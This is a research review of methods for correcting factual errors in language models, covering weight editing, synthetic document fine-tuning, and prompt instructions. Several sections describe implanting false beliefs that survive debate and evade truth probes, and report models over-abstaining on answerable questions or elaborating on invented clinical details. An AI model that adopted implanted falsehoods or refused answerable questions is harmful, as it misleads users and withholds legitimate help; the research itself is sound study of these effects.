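In one example from Huang and colleagues, a model names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. If an edit replaces Sutskever with Jakub Pachocki, the model's answer for the chief scientist's birthplace should also change, from Russia to Poland. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. Ye and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which edited models mostly failed to make these further changes.

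A likely reason is where ROME makes its change. In a question about the home country of Stern's husband, the new value at "Stern" makes the model more likely to output "Horacio Coppola". But the model recalls facts about Coppola when it reads his name, which isn't in the question.

Ye and colleagues argue more generally that an edit specifies the answer to one question, but countless settings of the weights would produce that answer. Those settings can produce different answers to every other question. So even when an edit succeeds on the edited question, the model's answer about Coppola's country depends on which setting the editing method happens to produce.

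When ROME and MEMIT search for a new value, they take very large steps, and most later methods have copied this setting. Ye and colleagues found that it produces values far outside the range the layer normally handles. Reducing MEMIT's step size to one-fiftieth of the usual setting was enough on its own to beat a method other researchers had designed specifically to make MEMIT's edits less crude. Part of knowledge editing's poor record may therefore come from bad settings that can be changed.

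They also argue that earlier tests of ripple effects used an unhelpful format. Those tests gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The home country of Grete Stern's husband is", and required the answer immediately. Ye and colleagues instead asked edited chatbots ordinary questions and let them answer freely. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 5 for agreement with the edited fact, and the researchers converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 after editing with ROME and 6.4 without editing. Most answers scored either full marks (56.7%) or zero (24.2%).

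In 81.3% of the correct answers analysed, the edited model worked through the steps in order. This fits the explanation above, because once the model has written "Horacio Coppola", the name is in its context and it can recall facts about Coppola as usual. Stronger models generally did better, which suggests that the skill comes from the model rather than the edit.

This is good evidence that old editing methods can do more than researchers thought, and the scoring is realistic. But the edits inserted invented facts, so the result may not carry over to the models' own errors. The same edited Qwen model also ranked ROME's new answer first for about two-thirds of the other questions about the same subject. So a chatbot that can work out the home country of Stern's husband might still tend to answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked where she studied.

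### The same answer to the opposite question

If an edit mainly ties a name to a new answer, the words between them may hardly affect the model's output. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* by adding the word "not". For example, they changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, then asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should not answer "English".

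They tested nine methods descended from ROME, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. The table gives their results for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, as the share of prompts that the model completed with the new answer.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
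| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

In Liu and colleagues' results for Wiki-Counterfact, no method gave the new answer to more than 8.2% of the negated prompts with Llama 3. This contradicts their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. Their main results also lack a comparison with the unedited model, so we can't tell how many of the failures in the third column came from the edit. An unedited model that has learned that Darrieux's mother tongue was French could reasonably, and correctly, continue "is not" with "English".

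The result in the last column is harder to dismiss. When the researchers edited the model with the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, the model then usually said that it *was* English. We would expect this from how these methods work. They search for a value at "Darrieux" that makes "English" the next word after the training sentence, and that value still makes "English" more likely when the "not" is gone. Someone who tried to correct an error by telling the model what is false could therefore teach it the falsehood.

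In another test, Liu and colleagues asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits on the CounterFact data, Qwen2.5 7B completed 93.4% of the prompts with the new answer, but gave the right verdict on only 37.3% of the statements. For example, it would often complete a prompt by giving English as Darrieux's mother tongue, but answer "false" when asked whether that was true. By the coherence standard for belief, the edits changed the model's output more than its beliefs.

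### Many edits in a row

A developer who maintains a chatbot would have to make corrections continually, and most methods work poorly when edits accumulate. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another and then tested all of them. The success rate averaged about 10% across six methods and three models. FT-M reached 40.5%, while the others averaged about 3%. But after the FT-M edits, Llama 3 kept its previous answers to only 0.4% of unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but corrected only about 2% of the errors.

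Small side effects can add up and undo an earlier edit. Suppose each new edit shifts Stern's value by only 5% of a full correction, in a direction unrelated to the previous shifts. The shifts partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 1,000 edits it would be about 1.6 full corrections (0.05 × √1000), more than enough to undo the original repair. In a smaller test with MEMIT, Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches, and the first batch failed as they added the later ones. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits at once, but no method they tried in batches reached 30%.

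Several papers from 2026 report much longer stable sequences of edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two recent editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, that held up over 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Both editors track the running average and spread of the signals they use to calculate edits, and use these figures to rescale each new signal. When the researchers removed this step, performance collapsed. With it, edits worked better when others had come before them, because the earlier edits had made the running figures more accurate.

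Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this limits the size of the updates and brings them closer and closer to right angles with one another, which would prevent the build-up in the example above. They also propose an editor, StableEdit, which starts with a warm-up phase to get good averages early. But their proof is about interference between edits, and a model can keep 20,000 edits intact without using any of them properly in a longer answer.

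Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, did test for this by having their models write answers without being fed the right tokens, as Yang and colleagues recommend. Their method, GLIME, retrains the model on some earlier edits with each new one and keeps new changes at right angles to important old ones. It also keeps training the model on pairs of better and worse replies to unrelated prompts, to preserve its ability to write normally.

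After 1,000 edits with GLIME, Llama 3.1 8B answered 83.0% of the edited questions correctly, and 80.0% of the rewordings. AlphaEdit appeared to score 91.2% with teacher forcing, but its score fell to 60.4% when the model wrote its own answers. In a run of 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit's performance deteriorated sharply after about 3,000, while GLIME's declined much less. Each GLIME edit took about nine seconds on a single graphics processor.

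This is a large improvement on the methods Yang and colleagues tested, and the evaluation was demanding. GLIME still handles ripple effects poorly, answering only 18.4% of multi-step questions correctly, against 7.9% for AlphaEdit. It also scored just 37.9% for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. The training on better and worse replies was essential for using the edited facts. Without it, GLIME still answered 82.6% of the edited questions correctly, but its score on multiple-choice questions about the same facts dropped from 63.3% to 1.4%.

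All of these experiments used models with at most 9 billion weights. The largest commercial models are much bigger, and failed recall probably causes a larger share of their errors. None of the tests separated failed recall from missing facts, so developers can't use the results to determine which kind of error editing fixes better. Users of commercial chatbots can't try editing because they have no access to the weights.

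Methods that don't change the weights may give the strongest results for long sequences of edits. LightEdit, introduced by Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, stores each correction as a sentence. For each question, a small classifier picks out any relevant sentences and adds them to the prompt. LightEdit then lowers the probability of the first token of the model's old answer. For Stern, it would supply the sentence about Coppola and make "Walter" less likely. If no stored sentence is relevant, the model answers as usual.

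On three datasets, LightEdit averaged 93–98% across edited questions, rewordings and unrelated questions, while AlphaEdit averaged 58–63% and ROME less than 4%. The models were again small, with 6 and 8 billion weights. Researchers classify LightEdit as knowledge editing, but it mostly fixes the input.

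## Training the model on text that states the correct fact

ROME and its successors use one sentence to compute a change to a few chosen matrices. In pretraining, a model learns facts much more slowly, by predicting the words of many pages that mention the same fact in different ways. A developer can imitate this by fine-tuning the model on documents that state the correct fact.

For Grete Stern, the documents might include an obituary that mentions "her husband, Horacio Coppola", a catalogue entry on Coppola that mentions "his wife, Grete Stern", and an article about the couple's studio in Buenos Aires. Training the model to predict this text makes "Horacio" more likely after several wordings. It also makes "Grete" more likely after Coppola's name, which an edit at the word "Stern" doesn't do. Training can adjust weights throughout the network, so nobody has to choose which ones should store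 the fact.

### How to make the documents

An obscure marriage may appear on only a handful of real pages, so developers have a language model write more. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested it mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, using this procedure:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
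2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then think of specific documents of each type and write them. Each runs to about 500 tokens.
3. Have a model criticise and revise every document once.
4. Put the same short tag at the start of each document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Fine-tune the model to predict all this text except the tag. The standard run used 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages.

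Without the fourth step, the model tended to bring up the new claim in answers to questions that had little to do with it. The tag signals when to start writing about the claim, so the model learns the content without learning to mention it everywhere.

Documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and didn't contradict one another. Realism mattered much less, and attributing the claim to famous institutions instead of invented ones made no difference. When Slocum and colleagues generated the same number of documents, 40,000, from more kinds of prompt, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the claim much more in indirectly related tasks.

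*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) found the same on a much smaller scale. The researchers taught small Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. One group of models trained on a single sentence in two formats, and another on 24 varied examples. The researchers then asked the models questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Models trained on the repeated sentence often restated the fact without answering the question. Accepting these replies raised their score by 26–28 percentage points, compared with 3–4 points for models trained on varied examples.

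### How deeply the model adopts the claim

Slocum and colleagues inserted 24 false claims into the model, one at a time, from four plausibility classes. To measure belief depth, they tested whether the model used each claim in related tasks (generality), whether it kept to the claim when challenged (robustness), and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements.

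| Class of false claim | Example | Could a specially trained probe tell it from true statements after document training? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Only for two claims out of five |
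| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

They compared document training with two methods that need less compute, prompting and model editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the one that worked best. For editing, they used AlphaEdit.

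The researchers tested generality with tasks that involved the inserted claim only indirectly. For example, they gave a model trained on the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F) tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and document-trained models both used the inserted claims in most such tasks, but less often when the claims were egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often inserting one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent picture.

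That comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which links a short subject to a short object. The researchers had to split each multi-paragraph story into single sentences to use it, and adding more rewordings of each sentence didn't help. A simple correction, such as the one about Stern's marriage, would suit the method better.

Prompting did not produce robust beliefs. When the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, the prompted models often dropped the false claim, while the document-trained models mostly kept it. The document-trained models also kept it through four rounds of debate with Claude, which pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B recover the truth, even with instructions to look for contradictions. It switched between the false and true versions within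 a single chain of reasoning at most 10% of the time.

Document training failed on the egregious claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but flagged it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text about gravity. The coherence standard for belief implies that this model learned the new law without fully giving up the old one.

After either prompting or document training, an ordinary truth probe classed most of the inserted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The last column of the table comes from a harder test. The researchers taught 20 false and 20 true claims together to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they hadn't taught. They trained probes to find any direction that separated true from false across 59 of the 60 topics, and tried each probe on the remaining one. A probe that succeeds may be detecting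 something other than disbelief, because the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probes' failure on the most plausible claims is more informative, because it suggests that no simple trace of their falsity remained.

Other results make deep adoption seem less certain. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false content and then had them play Guess the Capital, a game in which factual answers determine which card to choose. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, they chose the card that matched the false answer only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on corresponding true content. A developer who tested a correction only by asking the direct question could therefore greatly overestimate how deeply the model had adopted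 it.

### Inserting falsehoods and correcting errors

Researchers insert falsehoods because they make the effect of training easy to see. If a model's cake recipes use an oven temperature of 450 °F, that figure almost certainly came from the new documents. But a developer fixing an error would be inserting a truth, which may be easier or harder.

Training a model to believe a true claim should usually be easier than training it to believe a false one, because a true claim fits the other facts the model has learned. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a claim, compared with the true alternative, explained nearly 60% of the variation in success on most of their measures. Stern's marriage to Coppola doesn't conflict with basic knowledge of the world, so the claim that they married is more like the one about the golfer than the one about gravity.

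However, the result depends on how plausible the claim seems to the model, and some true claims seem implausible. For events after the end of the training data, the researchers picked surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and trained the model on text saying it hadn't happened. Before this training, the model already leaned towards many of these false claims. Correcting an outdated answer could therefore take more documents when the news is surprising, which is also when people are most likely to ask about it.

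The robustness that makes document training attractive is also a risk. If an editor misread Stern's biography and generated 40,000 documents saying she married Peterhans, the model might dispute the marriage record when a user showed it. In the debates, document-trained models often argued that Claude was wrong, citing supporting details from the invented story. Even a sound correction can introduce new errors, because nobody can write thousands of varied documents about one marriage from a short biography without making up some letters, guests or dates, and the model trains on those too.

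### Documents that flag a claim as false

People often correct an error by repeating it with a warning. A fact-checking article, for example, might say that a rumour is false and then describe it in detail. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) tested what models learn from such text. Training on documents that warned that a claim was false raised the models' measured belief in the claim from 2.5% to 88.6%. Training on the same documents without the warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings lowered belief by less than four points.

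The models understood the warnings. When the researchers put the same documents in the context instead of training on them, the models weren't misled. The models also mostly learned the negation correctly when it was in the same sentence as the claim.

The training penalty may explain this. Suppose a document begins with a warning and, several paragraphs later, contains the sentence "Grete Stern married Walter Peterhans". Training rewards the model for predicting "Walter" at that point, and the easiest way to do so is to make "Walter" more likely after "Grete Stern married", regardless of the warning. In "Grete Stern did not marry Walter Peterhans", by contrast, the word "not" is part of the phrase that the model learns to continue.

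Slocum and colleagues had found something similar when they put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked. Only one kind of label prevented learning for every class of claim, a system prompt in the training conversations that called the claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. The researchers suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers.

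The correction "It is false that Grete Stern married Walter Peterhans" is a poor choice for training text because it leaves the false sentence intact and puts the negation outside it. This makes it more like the flagged documents than "Stern did not marry Peterhans" is. Neither version names her husband. The safest text states that Stern married Horacio Coppola and doesn't mention Peterhans as a husband. This is a problem for developers who hope that fact-checks on the web will correct a model's belief in popular rumours, since a fact-check has to repeat the rumour.

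### Errors in facts that nobody meant to change

In 2024, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that teaching a model new facts can make it worse at recalling old ones. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S thousands of questions about people, places and works, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer in many attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of questions and answers that contained different shares of unknown facts.

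The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell, roughly according to this formula:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. The formula predicts an accuracy of 44.2% if the model learns a set of only known facts, and 28.6% if it learns a set of only unknown facts. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that weren't in the training set. For example, learning where certain places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

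Gekhman and colleagues could prevent most of the damage by stopping training early. But by then the model had learned only a small share of the unknown facts, so stopping early doesn't help someone who wants to teach the model those facts.

Later work found better ways to limit the damage. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with small Qwen and Llama models. In their main example, accuracy on known facts that they had left out of training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. They reduced the fall to about 2 points with self-distillation, which keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in the training and adds a second penalty:

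total penalty = prediction penalty + λ × distance from the frozen copy's probabilities

The number λ sets how strongly the second penalty counts. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, because it can make "Horacio" more likely after one question while keeping its probabilities elsewhere close to the copy's. Limiting how far the weights moved worked much less well.

They also traced the damage to similarity between names. They taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some of the places had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million facts about the realistic names, but by at most 4 points after a million facts about the codes. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan slightly towards Greece, just as the ROME edit to Stern's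 value shifted Auerbach's in the earlier example. Correcting biographies could cause the same problem, because people's names also resemble one another.

The mixture of new and known facts in the training set matters too. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies that gave each person's birth year, death year, university and subject of study. When all the training examples of one type, such as subjects of study, were new to the model, its accuracy on questions of that type about people it already knew fell by more than half. The same number of new facts did much less harm when the training set also included known facts of that type. Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training repaired much of the damage. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), however, reports that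 replaying old facts only partly prevented the loss. Still, a developer who teaches a model about some photographers' marriages would be wise to include other marriages that it already gets right.

One response is to remove unfamiliar facts from fine-tuning data, even true ones, which makes errors rarer but doesn't correct them. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stick to What You Know* for the example answers that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. They broke each answer into separate claims, asked the base model several questions about each claim, and had another model rewrite the answer without the claims the base model couldn't recall. When the resulting chatbot wrote biographies, evidence supported 56.2% of its claims, up from 36.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. But it declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, and the total number of supported claims fell by about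 half.

These studies mostly used short questions and answers to teach thousands of new facts. Teaching one claim through long documents mixed with web pages may do less harm, but it also has side effects. Slocum and colleagues' models brought up the inserted subject somewhat more often than the original model, even with the tag and the web pages. The LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts* describes a smaller experiment in which a model with 3 billion weights changed its answers on control topics that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion weights mostly preserved those answers, but didn't always apply the new claim to related claims.

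### The cost of one fact and of many

Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per claim to generate 40,000 documents with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. But the models usually began to adopt a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, which would cost $4–20 at the Haiku price. For plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents several times worked about as well as generating a large set.

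That is a small cost for fixing an important error, but it adds up over a long list. The text needed to teach a model 1,000 of the missing birthdays in the earlier example would cost $4,000–20,000, not including training.

Teaching a model corrections one after another can undo the earlier ones. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model 20 invented facts in sequence and then tested it on the first 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating a sentence, and 46% when they had used varied examples. They then taught one fact followed by ten others, varying the teaching method separately for the first fact and the later ones. Accuracy on the first fact depended almost entirely on how they taught the later ones. It was 44–48% when the later facts were taught with varied examples and 8–9% when they were taught with repeated sentences. The repeated sentences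 also changed the weights more, which may account for part of the difference.

The model still retained part of what it had learned about the forgotten facts. When it could no longer answer any question about a fact taught by repetition, the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the log probability it had gained in training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. These errors look more like failures of recall than missing facts, as do many of the errors in Calderon and colleagues' tests. Training on 20 facts with varied examples also lowered the model's score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly school mathematics and general knowledge, from 81.0% to 62.3%.

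Training on many facts at once can work much better, given enough text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) used 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia. A model devised ways to study each relevant article, such as putting events on a timeline or linking new facts to familiar ones, and then used them to write training text. The small Llama 3.1 8B answered 7% of the questions correctly before training, 16% after training on the articles themselves, and 66% after training on about 4 billion words of the study material. On a smaller scale, *PASTA* (2026), which trains a model on paraphrases of detailed material such as news articles, raised accuracy on the new facts from 2% to 82%.

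The articles in Lin and colleagues' test made up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When they added study material for 4 and then 16 times as many articles, the model recalled substantially fewer of the original facts. They recovered the loss by making larger changes to the weights at each step and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. Covering all 6 million articles took a trillion tokens, or roughly 170,000 per article.

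Training on facts in general helps less with any particular question. *AFCS* (2026) describes a method of generating text around individual facts. After training on 20 billion tokens of this text, a model with 32 billion weights improved from 5.9% to 9.1% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

For facts that have gone out of date, developers can continue pretraining on newer web pages. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, did this with six models of up to 8 billion weights, and five of them improved on average on questions about recent news. Five also improved on older news, probably because many of the newly collected pages had been on the web for years and reinforced what the models had learned before. But each model also answered between 8% and 13% of the true-or-false questions about older news correctly before the update and wrongly after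 it. Some of the earlier correct answers must have been lucky guesses, since guessing gets half of such questions right. Even so, users can't assume that an updated model will still get a question right because the old one did.

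## Changing the instructions and wording of the prompt

Training and editing are meant to put a fact into the model's weights, whereas an instruction such as "say so if you are unsure" can change the answer without supplying any fact about the question. This is because fine-tuning teaches chatbots to reply differently to different instructions.

In the earlier example, a model gave "Horacio" a probability of 0.50, "Walter" 0.30, and two other wrong names 0.20 between them. Suppose the instruction makes the model begin its reply with "I'm not sure" 60% of the time and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion. The model now gives the right name, Horacio, 20% of the time and a wrong name 20% of the time. It makes fewer errors but also gives fewer right answers, and half the names it gives are still wrong.

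Telling a model to abstain when it is unsure improves accuracy only if it abstains more often on questions it would get wrong than on questions it would get right. Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names, which suggests that models have some basis for telling these questions apart. Other instructions may help a model recall a fact it has stored, as thinking did in tests by Calderon and colleagues. But neither kind of instruction can supply a fact the model never learned.

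### False details in the question

Sometimes the error is already in the prompt. For example, "When did Grete Stern marry Walter Peterhans?" names the wrong husband, but a date is still a natural reply. The repair in this case is literally to fix the input.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested how often models accept invented details in a prompt. They wrote 300 clinical cases, which doctors checked, and put one invented test, sign or illness in each. HealthDay gives the examples of a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers gave the cases to six models with standard settings, with a cautionary prompt, and with the temperature at zero. They counted a response as a failure if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

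Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the caution as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The models failed in 66% of cases on average with standard settings, and in 44% with the caution. GPT-4o did best, with its failure rate falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, as we would expect if going along with the false detail was already the most probable reply.

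The effect was larger on a newer model. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues found in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025) that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on an invented detail in 65% of runs, but in only 7.67% when given a cautionary prompt. Nothing in the caution identifies serum neurostatin as fictitious. A plausible explanation is that the model could already recognise the term as unfamiliar, and the caution made it more likely to act on that.

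These reductions in false statements are real, but the failure rate counts only what the models did with the invented detail. It doesn't measure whether their other advice improved or whether the caution also made them doubt genuine tests. A model that questioned every unusual test would score perfectly but be of little use to a doctor. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that brief safety reminders also cut potentially harmful choices across 20 models from 16.6% to 10.1%, though that study measured choices between actions, not factual errors.

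Removing the false detail should work better than any caution. A model is very unlikely to bring up serum neurostatin if nobody has mentioned it. But someone has to know the detail is false, and a user who knew would seldom have included it. False claims can also be hard to spot in a realistic document. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study that added a fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. The study's findings suggest that current safeguards don't reliably catch a false claim written in familiar clinical language.

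Removing a false premise also doesn't fix the model's other errors. If the user instead asks "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the wording no longer makes the model more likely to answer Peterhans, but the model may still name him for the same reasons as before.

Questions can also leave out something the model needs. "When did she get married?" has no answer until we know who "she" is. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open models on questions like this. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they were less accurate than on complete questions but expressed no more doubt, so a user would get no warning. The paper also cites Watson and colleagues, who estimated that a large share of benchmark questions are underspecified and found that rewriting them raised accuracy. Rewriting these questions produces more right answers because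 it adds the missing information.

### Answering only when confident enough

Many users add an instruction to answer only if the model is sure. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o on 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers. They then added a fifth option, declining to answer, and told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a related test without multiple choice on 12 versions of four small open models, using 500 questions for the comparison below. The small models' results are averages calculated from Moon's figures.

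| Model and instruction | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, must choose an answer | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, may decline | 30 | 13 | 57 |
| Small models, told never to abstain | 47 | At most 53 | Few or none |
| Small models, told to abstain below 50% confidence and to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" | 6 | 1 | 93 |

By declining some questions, GPT-4o gave up about 34 right answers to avoid 23 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%, so it did slightly better than if it had declined at random. The prompt may have made GPT-4o too cautious, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, when they all had one.

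When one of GPT-4o's right answers was compared with one of its wrong answers, the model had assigned the right answer a higher probability about 90% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues found that this confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did, but the link was loose, so the model did not make full use of the information it had.

Steering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B also changed its confidence directly. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, but only 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Confidence therefore affects whether a model answers, and changing it can greatly alter the number of errors without teaching the model anything.

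A more precise instruction states a threshold, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident". Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% didn't make Moon's small models more cautious. When told to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 0.8 percentage points fewer questions at 90%. They already declined nearly everything at 50%, so there was little room for an increase. But without the line about abstaining, they declined 5.5 points fewer at 90% than at 50%.

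The wording mattered far more. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions with the threshold rule alone and 91% with the line about abstaining. They declined 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of the rule, and 55% with a line that permitted abstention without stating any threshold. One model declined 483 of 500 questions at the 50% threshold, although it got about 155 of those (32%) right when it had to answer.

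Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right. A model told its answer was 80% likely to be right should give it under a 50% threshold and withhold it under a 90% one. On a scale where 1 means following such rules exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, but raising the threshold still had little effect on how often they declined ordinary questions.

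Stronger models seem to respond more to a stated confidence threshold. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, and that GPT-4o did too in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. But GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered every question. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt on Gemma. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate.

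Giving a model the option to abstain can itself cause abstention. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" to the options for true-or-false questions, and accuracy dropped sharply. Adding an unrelated random word instead had a similar effect, which is hard to explain as genuine uncertainty. The models' reasoning and the activity in their middle layers still contained the right answers.

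But general instructions can make models abstain selectively. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a system prompt that described when to abstain, such as when there is too little evidence for a definite answer. Models abstained more often, but did not answer significantly fewer of the questions they should have answered. The benchmark includes questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and these may be easier for a model to recognise than questions about facts it has not learned.

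### Asking for a short answer

A short answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong. A one-sentence biography of Stern, for example, may not mention her husband. But leaving claims out doesn't make the remaining ones more reliable. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared short and detailed answers to 50 questions about supplied documents. The documents appeared to support the short answers better, but only because those answers made fewer claims. Relative to how much they tried to cover, the detailed answers contained more supported claims.

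Telling a model to be concise can also make errors more common. In *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, most models gave more misinformation with this instruction. Language models graded the answers, and such graders tend to score long answers higher, so the researchers checked the grades of 50 answers written with the instruction and 50 written without it. They found three grading errors in each group, which suggests that this bias didn't cause the result.

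One possible reason is that a short reply leaves no room to dispute a false premise. If someone asks what year Stern married Peterhans and wants only a few words, any year fits the request better than an explanation that she married someone else. Asking for an immediate answer may also prevent the model from writing the intermediate steps that help it recall facts.

Requests for brevity seem to discourage abstention too. In Moon's test, adding such a request to the 75% threshold rule lowered the share of declined questions from 20% to 9%. The effect was much larger on a model that Moon had trained to abstain. At the same threshold, adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to 93–94%.

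The same instruction can affect models differently. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that an instruction to be brief shortened large models' replies by 60% and small models' replies by only 15%. Someone who compares models under a brevity instruction may therefore be comparing both how closely they follow it and what they know.

### Asking the model to check its answer

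Checking gives a model a second chance to use what it has stored. But a model that never learned whom Stern married has nothing to check "Walter Peterhans" against. Asking the model how sure it is may not reveal the gap, since Moon's models stated almost complete confidence in nearly all their answers.

Moon got a more useful signal by presenting each answer to the model in a new conversation and asking whether it was correct. Moon used the probabilities the model gave to the two possible verdicts rather than the verdict itself. The raw probabilities were badly overconfident, so Moon rescaled them using questions with known answers. A separate program then showed the original answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold.

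At a 50% threshold, checking gave about 33 right answers and 13 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 6 right and 1 wrong when the models themselves decided whether to abstain. Checking let more answers through but didn't correct any wrong ones.

The rescaling also didn't always work on other questions. Moon fitted it on trivia questions and then applied it to questions about people and things of varying fame. At a 75% threshold, the system answered 29% of these questions, and fewer than 75% of its answers were right. Ordinary users can't rescale the scores in a chat window, so this kind of checking is mainly useful to developers.

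### When someone withdraws a reason

A user may object to the reason for an answer instead of the answer. Suppose a chatbot names Horacio Coppola and cites the Archive, and the user replies that the Archive's page is unreliable. The chatbot should stop relying on that page but still name Coppola if the New York Public Library's page also supports that answer.

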